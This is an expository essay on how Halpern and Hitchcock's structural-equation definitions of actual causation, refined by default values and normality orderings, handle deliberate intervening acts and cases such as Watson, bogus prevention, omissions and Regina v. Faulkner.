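# How Halpern–Hitchcock causal models single out a deliberate intervening act, and how far the verdict depends on the modeller

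## Intervening acts and the structural-equation definition of a cause

An intervening act is one person's act that comes between another person's earlier act and a harm. If the intervening act was deliberate, English and American courts often treat it as the cause of the harm and do not hold the earlier actor responsible, even if the harm would not have happened without the earlier act. Intervening acts also matter to the study of actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another, such as whether this match caused that fire, rather than general truths such as that smoking causes cancer. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Christopher Hitchcock, a philosopher at Caltech, have built a formal model of actual causation that is meant to reproduce the courts' judgement, among others.

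The standard pair of cases comes from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Anne negligently spills gasoline, Bob throws a cigarette into it, and there is a fire. Anne's negligence is a cause of the fire if Bob was careless but not if he acted out of malice, even though Anne did the same thing in both cases. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018) remark in *Graded Causation and Defaults* that this distinction often seems strange to philosophers and very natural to legal theorists.

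The example comes from a real case, *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & R.R. Co.*, decided by the Court of Appeals of Kentucky in 1910. One evening in June 1907, a tank car of gasoline derailed in Louisville, and vapour spread five or six hundred feet around it. Some hours later Charles Duerr struck a match, and the explosion threw John Watson out of bed and broke his jaw. Duerr testified that he was lighting a cigar and knew nothing about any gas. But the railroad had dismissed him that morning, and two witnesses claimed that twenty minutes before the blast they had heard him propose setting the gas on fire. The trial judge concluded that Duerr had acted maliciously and directed a verdict for the railroad. The appeal judges thought that a jury should decide whether he had. They reasoned that if Duerr was malicious, his act alone was the proximate cause, but if he was merely careless,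 the railroad would be liable for any negligence of its own, since somebody was always likely to strike a match in that street.

A claimant must usually show first that the harm would not have occurred but for the defendant's act, and then that the act was the "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning that nothing afterwards broke the chain between them. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the conditions that a later human act must meet to break the chain. Among other things, the later person must act voluntarily, without coercion, for motives that the defendant did not supply, and with serious fault, which usually means intention, sometimes recklessness, and never mere negligence. The other kind of event that breaks the chain is a very improbable one, such as a freakishly large natural event or a freak coincidence. An abnormality that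 already existed does not break it, so someone who injures a man with an abnormally thin skull is liable for the whole injury. An earlier version of the entry traces the metaphor of a broken chain to the habit of explaining an outcome by whatever interfered with the normal run of things.

It is less clear why a deliberate act should have this power. The Kentucky judges reasoned that the railroad could not have foreseen that anyone would set off the gas on purpose. Hart and Honoré instead relied on the act being freely chosen. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds two principles in their book, one about abnormality and one about choice. Under the choice principle, a "free deliberate and informed act" relieves the earlier actor of causal responsibility even when the act was natural and probable. In most cases the judges' reason and Hart and Honoré's lead to the same verdict,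 because malicious acts are both free and unusual. They lead to different verdicts when malice is to be expected, and a theory based on normality can accommodate the judges' reason more easily than Hart and Honoré's.

Many legal scholars reject the idea. Jane Stapleton and Richard Wright hold that once the but-for question is answered, the rest is legal policy, and Stapleton has called judges' appeals to common sense an empty slogan. A milder objection is that criteria suited to explaining a fire may not be suited to deciding who pays for it. Halpern and Hitchcock's project does not depend on resolving this dispute, because they want a framework that can represent causal judgements and leave it to others to argue over which considerations should shape them.

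### Structural equations

The framework starts from structural-equation models. Such a model consists of a set of variables together with equations for how each would respond if others changed. The usual first example is a forest fire. An arsonist drops a lit match, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. Three variables are enough:

- $L$ is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not;
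- $MD$ is 1 if the arsonist drops the match and 0 if not;
- $FF$ is 1 if there is a forest fire and 0 if not.

What the equation for $FF$ should be depends on the forest. Where the wood is dry enough for either source to start a fire, it is

$$FF = \max(L, MD),$$

which makes $FF$ equal to 1 as soon as one of the two is 1. Where the wood is so wet that it takes both,

$$FF = \min(L, MD).$$

The equals sign in a structural equation works like an assignment in a computer program. The values on the right determine the value on the left, but not the reverse. For example, a fire started by a barbecue does not cause lightning to strike.

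No other variable in the model determines $L$ or $MD$, so they are its root variables. Their values come from outside, from the weather and from whatever was going on in the arsonist's head. The model does not try to describe any of that. It bundles the outside factors into a single item $U$ with four possible settings, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the first number for the lightning and the second for the match. One setting of the outside factors is a context, and it fixes what actually happens. In the context $(1,1)$ the lightning strikes, the match falls, and the forest burns under either equation. (Halpern and Hitchcock keep to models without feedback loops, which guarantees that a context gives every variable exactly one value.)

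To find out what would have happened without the match, the modeller intervenes on $MD$, replacing the equation that normally determines it with $MD = 0$, and then recalculates the other variables. The notation for this intervention is $[MD \leftarrow 0]$. In the dry forest, in the context $(1,1)$, $[MD \leftarrow 0](FF=1)$ is true because the lightning still starts a fire, while $[L \leftarrow 0, MD \leftarrow 0](FF=0)$ is true because nothing starts one. Beyond the variable it sets, an intervention can affect only variables downstream, so setting $FF$ to 0, say by sending in the fire brigade early, leaves the lightning and the match as they were.

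Halpern and Hitchcock define causes using models that already contain causal information. They argue that this is not circular, because the equations record only what would follow from various interventions, and a further step is needed to conclude that one particular event caused another. They also think the equations are objective once the modeller has chosen suitable variables, but what counts as a cause still depends on that choice. If a model has no variable for unattended campfires, no campfire can be a cause of the fire in that model, even if many campers were in the woods that night.

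### The but-for test and its failure

The simplest way to take the further step is the but-for test, which is also the lawyers' main test for the first hurdle. Write $(M,\vec{u}) \models \varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is true in model $M$ in context $\vec{u}$". Then $X = x$ is a but-for cause of $\varphi$ if both actually happened and there is some other value $x'$ such that

$$(M,\vec{u}) \models [X \leftarrow x']\,\neg\varphi.$$

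In the wet forest, this gives a sensible answer. The fire would not have happened if either the lightning or the match had been absent, so both are but-for causes.

The but-for test fails in the dry forest. Either the match or the lightning would have burned the forest without the other, so the test counts neither as a cause, although both obviously started the fire. Courts do not accept that result. If two huntsmen independently shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed, both are liable for the death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, courts nearly always impose liability even when the other sufficient cause was a natural event, so the arsonist could not expect to escape liability because of the lightning.

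In a second kind of failure, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test too. In this case, people want to say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not.

### The 2005 definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but allowed it to run under altered circumstances. The fire does depend on the lightning if one supposes that nobody dropped a match. It is hard to say which suppositions should be allowed. If all were, Billy's throw would also count as a cause, because the outcome depends on it if one supposes that Suzy never threw. In their 2005 definition, $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ stands for the candidate cause, which may be one event or several together, and $\varphi$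 stands for the outcome. The candidate is an actual cause of the outcome, relative to a model $M$ and a context $\vec{u}$, if the following three clauses hold:

**AC1.** Both really happened: $(M,\vec{u}) \models \vec{X} = \vec{x}$ and $(M,\vec{u}) \models \varphi$.

**AC2.** The variables inside the model divide into two groups, $\vec{Z}$ and $\vec{W}$, with $\vec{X}$ in $\vec{Z}$. Roughly, $\vec{Z}$ is the path from cause to outcome and $\vec{W}$ is everything off to the side. There are values $\vec{x}'$ for the candidate and $\vec{w}$ for the side variables such that:

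- (a) with the side variables at $\vec{w}$, changing the candidate removes the outcome: $(M,\vec{u}) \models [\vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w},\, \vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\,\neg\varphi$;
- (b) with the candidate left at its actual value, the outcome still occurs, whichever of the side variables move to $\vec{w}$ and whichever of the path variables go back to their actual values $\vec{z}^*$: $(M,\vec{u}) \models [\vec{Z}' \leftarrow \vec{z}^*,\, \vec{W}' \leftarrow \vec{w},\, \vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}]\,\varphi$ for every subset $\vec{W}'$ of $\vec{W}$ and every subset $\vec{Z}'$ of $\vec{Z}$.

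**AC3.** $\vec{X}$ is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

In the dry forest with context $(1,1)$, the lightning, $L = 1$, is an actual cause of the fire. AC1 holds because lightning struck and the forest burned, and AC3 holds because $L = 1$ is a single event. For AC2, let $\vec{W} = \{MD\}$ and set $MD = 0$, so that no match is dropped. If $L$ is also set to 0, there is no fire, which satisfies (a). If $L$ is set back to 1, the forest burns whether $MD$ is 0 or keeps its actual value of 1, and setting $FF$ to its actual value of 1 doesn't change this, so (b) holds as well. The same argument with $L$ and $MD$ exchanged shows that the match is also an actual cause.

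Clause (b) has no work to do in that example, and its purpose only becomes visible with the rocks. A model with just two throws and a bottle would have the equation $BS = \max(ST, BT)$, where $ST$ and $BT$ stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws and $BS$ for the bottle shattering. That is the dry forest over again, and no definition could favour Suzy in it. So Halpern and Pearl add two variables, $SH$ for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and $BH$ for Billy's rock hitting it while it is still intact:

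$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = \min(BT,\, 1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH).$$

Setting $ST = 0$ does not show that Billy's throw was a cause. It satisfies clause (a), since the bottle survives if neither child throws. But clause (b) requires that the bottle still shatter when $BH$ is returned to its actual value, which is 0 because Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With $ST = 0$ and $BH = 0$, the bottle does not shatter. Suzy's throw passes the corresponding test, because her rock hits whether or not Billy throws.

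The requirement covering every subset of $\vec{W}$ was added in the 2005 version of the definition, after Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the 2001 version. In their example, a prisoner dies if $A$ loads $B$'s gun and $B$ shoots, or if $C$ loads and shoots his own gun. $A$ loads $B$'s gun, $B$ does not shoot, and $C$ shoots the prisoner dead. The 2001 version counts $A$'s loading as a cause of death, because the death depends on it if we suppose that $B$ shot and $C$ did not. The 2005 version also requires that the prisoner still die if $A$ loads, $C$ does not shoot, and $B$ holds his fire as he actually did. The prisoner would survive in that case, so $A$'s loading is not a cause under the 2005 version.

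### The modified definition

A decade later Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed the rule about side variables. In the 2005 definition $\vec{w}$ may be any values that survive clause (b), including ones that never occurred. In the modified definition the side variables may only be held at the values they actually had:

$$(M,\vec{u}) \models [\vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w}^*,\, \vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\,\neg\varphi, \quad \text{where } \vec{w}^* \text{ are the actual values of } \vec{W}.$$

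This is the only difference, and it makes clause (b) superfluous, because the outcome must occur when the candidate and everything else have their actual values. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe a cause as a but-for cause conditional on some fact that was actually true. Suzy's throw qualifies because, given that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived if she had not thrown.

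The verdict on the dry forest changes. Showing that lightning alone was a cause required supposing that no match fell, but a match did fall, and holding $MD$ at its actual value of 1 guarantees a fire. The pair $L = 1$ and $MD = 1$ passes the test, because changing both prevents the fire and changing only one does not. Lightning and the match are now each only part of a cause. This can be seen as a loss, since people readily call each of them a cause, or as a gain, since the definition now distinguishes the forest where either source is enough from the one where both are needed. Halpern sees some merit in both views. He also admits that he knows of no way to prove any definition correct, and that the most one can do is show that it is useful.

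The choice of definition does not matter in simple cases, because Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all the versions. He also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the 2005 one, so the modified definition is stricter.

### The problem of isomorphism

Both definitions take only a model and a context as input, so two stories with the same equations and the same pattern of actual values must get the same verdict, whatever the stories are about. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism. Their main illustration is a case of bogus prevention that Hitchcock adapted from Eric Hiddleston.

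Assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to put it in Victim's coffee. Bodyguard adds an antidote to the coffee, which would have neutralised the poison. Victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people say the antidote did not cause the survival, because there was no poison for it to counteract.

Let $A$ be 1 if Assassin puts in the poison, $B$ be 1 if Bodyguard puts in the antidote, and $VS$ be 1 if Victim survives. Victim survives if there is no poison or if there is antidote:

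$$VS = \max(1 - A,\, B).$$

This case has the same structure as the dry forest, with the absence of poison in place of the lightning, the antidote in place of the match, and survival in place of the fire. In both cases, two conditions are present and each is sufficient for the outcome. The 2005 definition therefore makes the antidote a cause of survival, because survival would depend on it if Assassin had poisoned the coffee, just as it makes the match a cause of the fire. Under the modified definition, neither the antidote nor the match is a cause by itself, but each is part of one. Halpern finds it not so unreasonable to call the antidote part of a cause, though he allows that intuitions may differ. But because the equations have the same form in both cases, they can't capture the view that the match did something and the antidote did nothing.

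The coffee problem can be solved by adding a variable $PN$ for whether any poison actually gets neutralised, with $PN = \min(A, B)$ and $VS = \max(1 - A, PN)$. Halpern and Hitchcock mention this solution in a footnote as arguably the better one. In the actual story $PN$ is 0, and the antidote now fails clause (b) just as Billy's throw did. The two stories therefore matched partly because the modeller had left that variable out. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, treats this dependence on the model as a recurring difficulty for the whole approach, because stories told in ordinary language don't come with a preferred set of variables.

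This approach is harder to apply to Anne and Bob. The fire needs both the spilled gasoline and the burning cigarette, so the equation is a minimum, as in the wet forest, and Anne's spill and Bob's throw are both but-for causes. They are causes under every version of the definition, whether Bob was careless or malicious. Adding his state of mind to the model does not help, since either carelessness or malice would lead him to throw the cigarette, and swapping the two variables in his equation would change nothing. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that the difference has to come from outside the equations, and they look for it in how normal each situation is.

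## Default values, the normality ordering and graded causes

A man usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00. One evening, unusually bad traffic delays him until 6:10. He would have been home on time if he had left at 5:20, but people blame the traffic rather than the time he left. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) uses this example to introduce an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. When people imagine how things could have turned out differently, they tend to change the exceptional parts of the story and leave the routine parts alone. The structural-equation definitions accept any alternative that passes the formal test, whether it changes something exceptional or something routine. Halpern proposed restricting the test to alternatives that are normal enough. Halpern and Hitchcock published a fuller version in June 2015, in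 which normality also ranks the causes that remain.

### Default values

The modeller begins by giving variables default values, which Halpern and Hitchcock also call typical values. A variable's default value is the value it has unless something unusual happens. For example, the default is that there is no lightning on a given evening.

Halpern and Hitchcock draw on the ideas of defaults, typicality and normality. A default is what one assumes without further information. People who know only that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, and they take it back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Typicality is a little stronger, because it implies that flying is characteristic of birds and not just common among them. "Normal" can refer to a statistical norm, which is what usually happens, or to a prescriptive norm, which is what ought to happen. Prescriptive norms include moral rules, laws,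 company policies and the way a heart or a car engine is supposed to work.

Statistical and prescriptive norms can conflict, because most people may break a rule. Halpern and Hitchcock group them together anyway, because people often use one as a stand-in for the other. For example, less than a hundred years ago, schools often forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hands, as most people do. Halpern and Hitchcock regard the step from "most people do" to "everyone should" as a fallacy, but they think the example shows how easily people slide between the two senses. They offer no theory of which value is the default in a given case. The modeller supplies the defaults and has to be able to defend them.

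### From defaults to an ordering of worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock then rank whole worlds. A world assigns a value to every variable inside the model, for example $MD = 1$, $L = 0$, $FF = 0$ in the forest, where someone drops a match, no lightning strikes and there is no fire. A world does not have to obey the equations, and in the dry forest this one doesn't. (Their definition of a world mentions the "exogenous" variables, which are the outside factors. This is a misprint for "endogenous", the variables inside the model, as their forest example makes clear. Rosenberg and Glymour (2018), in *Review of Joseph Halpern, Actual Causality*, quote the same definition from Halpern's open-access book *Actual Causality* (2016), which has the right word.)

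The symbol $\succeq$ stands for "at least as normal as", so $s \succeq s'$ puts world $s$ either level with world $s'$ or above it. This normality ordering must be a partial preorder, which means that every world is at least as normal as itself, and that if $s \succeq s'$ and $s' \succeq s''$, then $s \succeq s''$. If $s \succeq s'$ but not the reverse, then $s$ is strictly more normal, written $s \succ s'$. If both hold, the worlds are equally normal, written $s \equiv s'$. If neither holds, they are incomparable. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, also stress that incomparable worlds are not equally normal. The person ranking them is not prepared to call either one more normal, or to rank them as equally normal.

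To get from defaults to an ordering, the modeller compares two worlds variable by variable:

- If at least one variable has a more typical value in $s$ than in $s'$, and no variable has a less typical one, then $s \succ s'$.
- If some variables are more typical in $s$ and others are more typical in $s'$, the worlds are incomparable, unless the modeller has a particular reason to weigh one departure against another, such as a scale of how serious different kinds of misconduct are.

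This works directly for root variables. Variables that depend on others need a further rule, because what is typical for them depends on what has already happened. Forest fires are rare, but a fire is to be expected after lightning has struck dry wood. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore assume that such a variable behaves typically when it obeys its equation, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. If a world differs from the actual one only in the value of a root variable and the consequences of that change, then whether it is more normal depends on whether the new value is more typical than the old one.

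Rules like these are also needed in practice, because a model with nine yes-or-no variables has 512 worlds, too many to rank by hand. The 2013 paper is about how to represent the ordering compactly.

In Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, the equations alone determine what would have happened if things had been different. In the theories of Peter Menzies and Franz Huber, the normality ordering also helps determine which counterfactual statements are true. Two people who use Halpern and Hitchcock's theory with the same equations but different orderings can therefore agree on every counterfactual and still disagree about the cause.

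### The normality requirement

The altered world that satisfies clause AC2, in which the outcome is missing, is the witness for the candidate cause. Halpern and Hitchcock add a requirement to clause (a):

$$s_{\vec{X} = \vec{x}',\, \vec{W} = \vec{w},\, \vec{u}} \;\succeq\; s_{\vec{u}}.$$

The left side is the world that results from setting the candidate to $\vec{x}'$ and the side variables to $\vec{w}$, and the right side is the actual world. A witness that is less normal than the actual world, or incomparable with it, does not count.

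In 2008 Halpern tried a simpler condition, that the witness be strictly more normal than what happened, but he gave it up because it gives the wrong result for elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning votes ought to be a cause of the victory. But if every pattern of votes is equally normal, no witness meets the condition, and no vote would be a cause.

The stock example of the requirement is a match and the oxygen it burns in. Let $ML$ be 1 if someone lights a match, $O$ be 1 if oxygen is present and $F$ be 1 if there is a fire, with $F = \min(ML, O)$. All three are actually 1, and both the match and the oxygen are but-for causes. By default there is oxygen and there is no lit match. Taking away the match therefore makes the world more normal, and taking away the oxygen makes it less normal:

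$$(ML=0,\, O=1,\, F=0) \;\succ\; (ML=1,\, O=1,\, F=1) \;\succ\; (ML=1,\, O=0,\, F=0).$$

The world on the left is the witness for the match, and it passes. The world on the right is the witness for the oxygen, and it fails, so the oxygen is only a background condition. If the fire instead breaks out in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the equation stays the same but the default for $O$ is 0. The witness for the oxygen then passes too, so the oxygen is a cause of the fire.

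The philosopher Jonathan Livengood suggested to Halpern and Hitchcock that the match might still be the main cause in the chamber, because lighting it is a change and the oxygen was there all along. They reply that one can represent this view too, by taking the chamber's initial state as the default. This is a fair reply for a framework meant to represent many opinions, but it also means that we can't use the framework to decide which opinion about the chamber is right.

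Many philosophers think it is a mistake to pick out the match. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis had nothing to say about what he called "principles of invidious discrimination" among them. Halpern and Hitchcock agree that all the conditions have the same status in the equations. But they think that judgements of actual causation have a different purpose, to assign responsibility after the event, and are useful partly because they are selective. Lewis placed this selection in a later step, when people choose which cause to mention, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock put it in the definition of a cause.

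### Four views of a neighbour who did nothing

A homeowner goes on holiday during hot, dry weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. Philosophers agree that the flowers would have lived if the weather had been cool or if the neighbour had watered them, but they disagree about whether the neighbour's omission was a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that this disagreement is about normality.

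Let $H$ be 1 if the weather is hot, $NW$ be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and $FD$ be 1 if they die, with $FD = \min(H,\, 1 - NW)$. Only three worlds matter:

- "actual" is $(H=1,\, NW=0,\, FD=1)$;
- "cool" is $(H=0,\, NW=0,\, FD=0)$, the witness for the heat;
- "watered" is $(H=1,\, NW=1,\, FD=0)$, the witness for the omission.

| View of omissions | Defended by | Ordering | Verdict on the omission |
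|---|---|---|---|
| They are never causes | Helen Beebee, Michael Moore | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | Not a cause |
| They are genuine causes | David Lewis, Jonathan Schaffer | cool ≡ watered ≻ actual | As good a cause as the heat |
| They have a secondary status | Phil Dowe, Ned Hall | cool ≻ watered ⪰ actual | A cause, but a worse one than the heat |
| It depends on what the person was supposed to do | Sarah McGrath | watered ⪰ actual only if the neighbour was supposed to water | A cause only if she was supposed to water |

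Each ordering has a drawback. Beebee and Moore's view requires a clear line between acts and omissions, but it is hard to say whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding his breath is acting or omitting to act. Lewis and Schaffer's view counts every neighbour in the street as a cause, including those nobody asked to water anything. Halpern and Hitchcock also describe this view more loosely, saying that the gap between "cool" and "watered" is small. But an ordering contains no distances, so their formalism can express the view only as an exact tie.

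McGrath's view raises the question of which norm to use. Livengood raised the case where the homeowner has asked the neighbour to water the flowers but the neighbour is known to be unreliable. The prescriptive norm makes watering them the default, while the statistical norm makes not watering them the default. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would find her just as culpable but call her less of a cause, because some of the causal responsibility would go to the homeowner for choosing her. They leave the right ordering to further experiment and moral argument.

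### Poison, antidotes and broken equations

In bogus prevention, Bodyguard puts antidote in Victim's coffee, but Assassin has put no poison in it. The 2005 definition still counts the antidote as a cause of Victim's survival. By default nobody puts poison or antidote in coffee, so $A$ and $B$ both have the default value 0. The actual world is $(A=0,\, B=1,\, VS=1)$, and the only witness for the antidote is $(A=1,\, B=0,\, VS=0)$. The actual world is more typical in its lack of poison and the witness is more typical in its lack of antidote, so the two are incomparable. The witness therefore does not count, and the antidote is not a cause. In the dry forest, by contrast, the witness has neither lightning nor match. It is more normal than the actual world in both respects, so the lightning and the match remain causes.

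Assassin's restraint has the same witness as the antidote, so it is not a cause of the survival either. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive. A more serious objection came from some of their readers, who thought it quite typical for an assassin to poison someone, because that is what assassins do. If the default for $A$ were 1, the witness would be more typical in both respects, and the antidote would again be a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that poisoning is morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view.

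The rule about obeying equations matters in another coffee story, where two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a murder. One adds an antidote. The other waits until it is safely in the cup and then adds poison, which he would not have done otherwise. Let $B$ be 1 if the antidote goes in and $P$ be 1 if the poison goes in, so that

$$P = B, \qquad VS = \max(B,\, 1-P).$$

All three variables are 1. Holding $P$ at 1 and removing the antidote kills the victim, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under both the 2005 definition and the modified one. Most people disagree, since the antidote only countered a threat that it had caused. If $P$ had the default 0, the ordering would not help, because the witness $(B=0,\, P=1,\, VS=0)$ has the same poison as the actual world and no antidote, so it would be at least as normal. But poison without antidote breaks the equation $P = B$.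 This makes $P$ less typical in the witness than in the actual world, so the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote is no longer a cause.

The same rule gives a bad result in the case of a backup assassin. An assassin poisons a drink, and if he had not, his backup would have. Showing that the assassin caused the death requires a witness world in which he does not poison the drink and the backup still does nothing. But in that world the backup violates his equation, which requires him to act. The witness is therefore incomparable in normality with the actual world, and the rule implies that the assassin did not cause the death. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this by treating it as typical for the backup not to poison anyone, whatever the assassin does, and they acknowledge that this is an exception to their assumption.

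Another solution is to add a variable for whether the backup is ready. The 2005 definition lets the modeller set that variable to "not ready", and the resulting world has no assassins at work and satisfies every equation. The modified definition does not allow this, because the backup actually was ready.

The example of Suzy and Billy raises the same problem. Under the modified definition, the witness for Suzy's throw is a world in which she does not throw and Billy throws but does not hit the bottle, although his aim is perfect. Halpern concedes in his book that if this world is abnormal, Suzy's throw is not a cause and only the two throws together are, a result he calls inappropriate. He then suggests that the world does not seem so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour object that his only reason for saying this is that he needs it to be true, and they have a point, since Billy's accuracy made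 the example difficult.

### Ranking the causes that remain

Several causes may meet the requirement, but people asked for a cause usually mention only one. Halpern and Hitchcock explain this by ranking causes. A witness is a best witness for a cause if no other witness for that cause is more normal, and one cause is better than another if its best witness is more normal. They expect people to be more willing to call something a cause the more normal its best witness is compared with those of other causes. When people speak of "the" cause, they mean the best one. If the best witnesses of two causes are incomparable, neither cause is better.

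Halpern and Hitchcock's main evidence is an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but in practice both do, despite repeated email reminders. One Monday morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to take down an important message, but there are no pens left. Participants read either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, and rated their agreement from −3 to +3. The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

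Justin Sytsma, Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a weaker but still statistically significant effect. The average rating was 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so participants on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the professor had caused the problem. In a version where professors were also allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant's conduct was the same. Halpern and Hitchcock take this as a sign that causal judgements are partly comparative, so that people see the assistant as more of a cause when the professor is less blameworthy.

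In the model, $PT$ is 1 if the professor takes a pen, $AT$ is 1 if the assistant does, and $PO = \min(PT, AT)$ is 1 if there is a problem. The professor's witness is the world where only the assistant takes a pen, and the assistant's witness is the world where only the professor does. Professors are not supposed to take pens, so the professor's witness is more normal than the assistant's, and the professor is the better cause.

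How much better a cause the professor is depends on the assistant's default. If assistants typically take pens, as the story states, a world in which the assistant leaves them alone is less normal than the actual one, so the normality requirement rules out the assistant as a cause. If taking and leaving pens are equally typical for assistants, the assistant is still a cause, but a worse one. Professors in this department also habitually take pens, so if frequency alone set the defaults, both witnesses would be less normal than the actual world and neither person would be a cause. The model therefore fits the ratings only if the department's rule sets the professor's default.

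The modeller must also be able to identify the norm before judging the cause. A rule about who may take pens meets this condition, but a rule against causing problems would not, because the modeller would have to decide whether Smith had caused the problem before deciding whether Smith had broken the rule.

### A match, a ship and a suicide

Grading also helps with long causal chains. Halpern and Hitchcock's example is *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case from 1877. As they tell it, a lit match set fire to a cask of rum aboard a ship, the ship burned, Lloyd's lost a great deal of money on the insurance, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued for compensation, and the court ruled that the negligent lighting of the match was not a cause of his death in the legally relevant sense.

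Their model has five root variables, for the match ($ML$), rum near the match ($R$), other flammable material near the rum ($FM$), insurance with Lloyd's ($LI$) and the executive's unstable state of mind ($EU$). The other four variables form the chain:

$$RI = \min(ML, R), \quad SD = \min(RI, FM), \quad LL = \min(SD, LI), \quad ES = \min(LL, EU).$$

The rum ignites, the ship is destroyed, Lloyd's suffers a loss, and the executive commits suicide. Every variable has the value 1, and every root variable has the default value 0.

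The suicide depends on the match only if the rum, the flammable material, the insurance and the unstable executive are all in place. The witness for the match therefore has no match but keeps the other four atypical conditions. This world is slightly more normal than the actual one, so the match is a cause. The suicide depends on Lloyd's loss as long as the executive is unstable. The 2005 definition allows the modeller to set the match, the rum, the flammable material and the insurance to 0 as well, which leaves a world with one atypical condition. The loss is therefore a much better cause of the suicide than the match.

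On this account, a cause is weaker when it needed more circumstances, or stranger ones, to produce its effect. The length of the chain and the time that passed do not weaken it. Lewis called a similar phenomenon sensitive causation. In his example, he writes a strong letter of recommendation that gets one candidate a job. This pushes a second candidate to another university and a third to yet another, where the third meets a spouse and has a child who later dies. Lewis held that the letter was a cause of the death, but that this depended on an elaborate set of details.

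The result for *Faulkner* depends on the 2005 definition. Under the modified definition, the side variables must keep their actual values, so the witness for Lloyd's loss is a world in which an insured ship burns and Lloyd's loses nothing. This world violates the equation for $LL$, so it is less normal than the actual world and the loss does not count as a cause. The match still counts, because removing it violates no equation. The match would then be a cause of the suicide and the loss would not, even though the match is more remote, which is the reverse of what grading was supposed to explain.

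### Earlier and later versions

The 2008 version used numbers. Each world has a rank, which is a natural number or infinity, and higher ranks are more exceptional. If $\kappa(s)$ is the rank of world $s$, the changed values of the candidate and the side variables must hold in some world $s$ with

$$\kappa(s) \leq \kappa(s_{\vec{u}}).$$

The test is much the same as the later one, but it uses numerical ranks, so any two worlds can be compared. In the coffee example, Halpern gives rank 0 to worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to worlds with one of them and rank 2 to worlds with both. He concludes that the antidote is not a cause because the witness is less normal than the actual world. But by these ranks, the witness (poison only) and the actual world (antidote only) are equally normal, so the witness passes the test and the antidote is a cause. To exclude it, the modeller would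 have to rank poison alone as more exceptional than antidote alone. Halpern and Hitchcock later called such an ordering not so natural, and they consider it an advantage of their version that the modeller can leave the two worlds uncompared.

Ranks work better for a hospital with 100 doctors. Billy is ill, doctor 1 is assigned to him and forgets to treat him, and the other 99 do not treat him either. Halpern gives these ranks:

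- 0 if no doctor is assigned and none treats Billy;
- 1 if one doctor is assigned and treats him;
- 2 if one doctor is assigned and nobody treats him, which is what happened;
- 3 if one doctor is assigned and a different one treats him.

The witness for doctor 1's omission has rank 1 and passes, while the witness for any other doctor's omission has rank 3 and fails. The default for treating Billy depends on who was assigned to him, so giving each doctor a fixed default would not work. Halpern made the same point against proposals by Hitchcock and by Ned Hall that gave each variable a single normal setting.

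Halpern returned to the subject in his 2016 book, where section 3.5 is called "An Alternative Approach to Incorporating Normality". It moves the ordering from worlds to sets of contexts. Write $[\![\psi]\!]$ for the set of contexts in which $\psi$ is true when the equations run without interference. In the wording that Rosenberg and Glymour quote, the set in which the witness holds must be "at least as likely as the set of contexts satisfying" the candidate and the outcome:

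$$[\![\vec{X} = \vec{x}' \wedge \vec{W} = \vec{w} \wedge \neg\varphi]\!] \;\succeq\; [\![\vec{X} = \vec{x} \wedge \varphi]\!].$$

This avoids the problem of broken equations, since a context always produces a world that obeys them. To assess Suzy's throw, we now compare the contexts in which she does not throw and Billy's rock does not hit with those in which she throws and the bottle shatters. The first group includes contexts in which neither child throws, which may be ordinary. In *Faulkner*, every context without the match is also a context without Lloyd's loss, so the witness set for the loss is at least as likely as the one for the match, and the loss ranks at least as high.

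Rosenberg and Glymour object that Suzy's throw passes only if Billy probably would not have thrown or is a poor shot. Halpern claims that it passes even if Billy is a rock-throwing machine, because it may not be very abnormal for such a machine not to throw, or to miss. Rosenberg and Glymour reasonably ask how unlikely something must be before it counts as abnormal.

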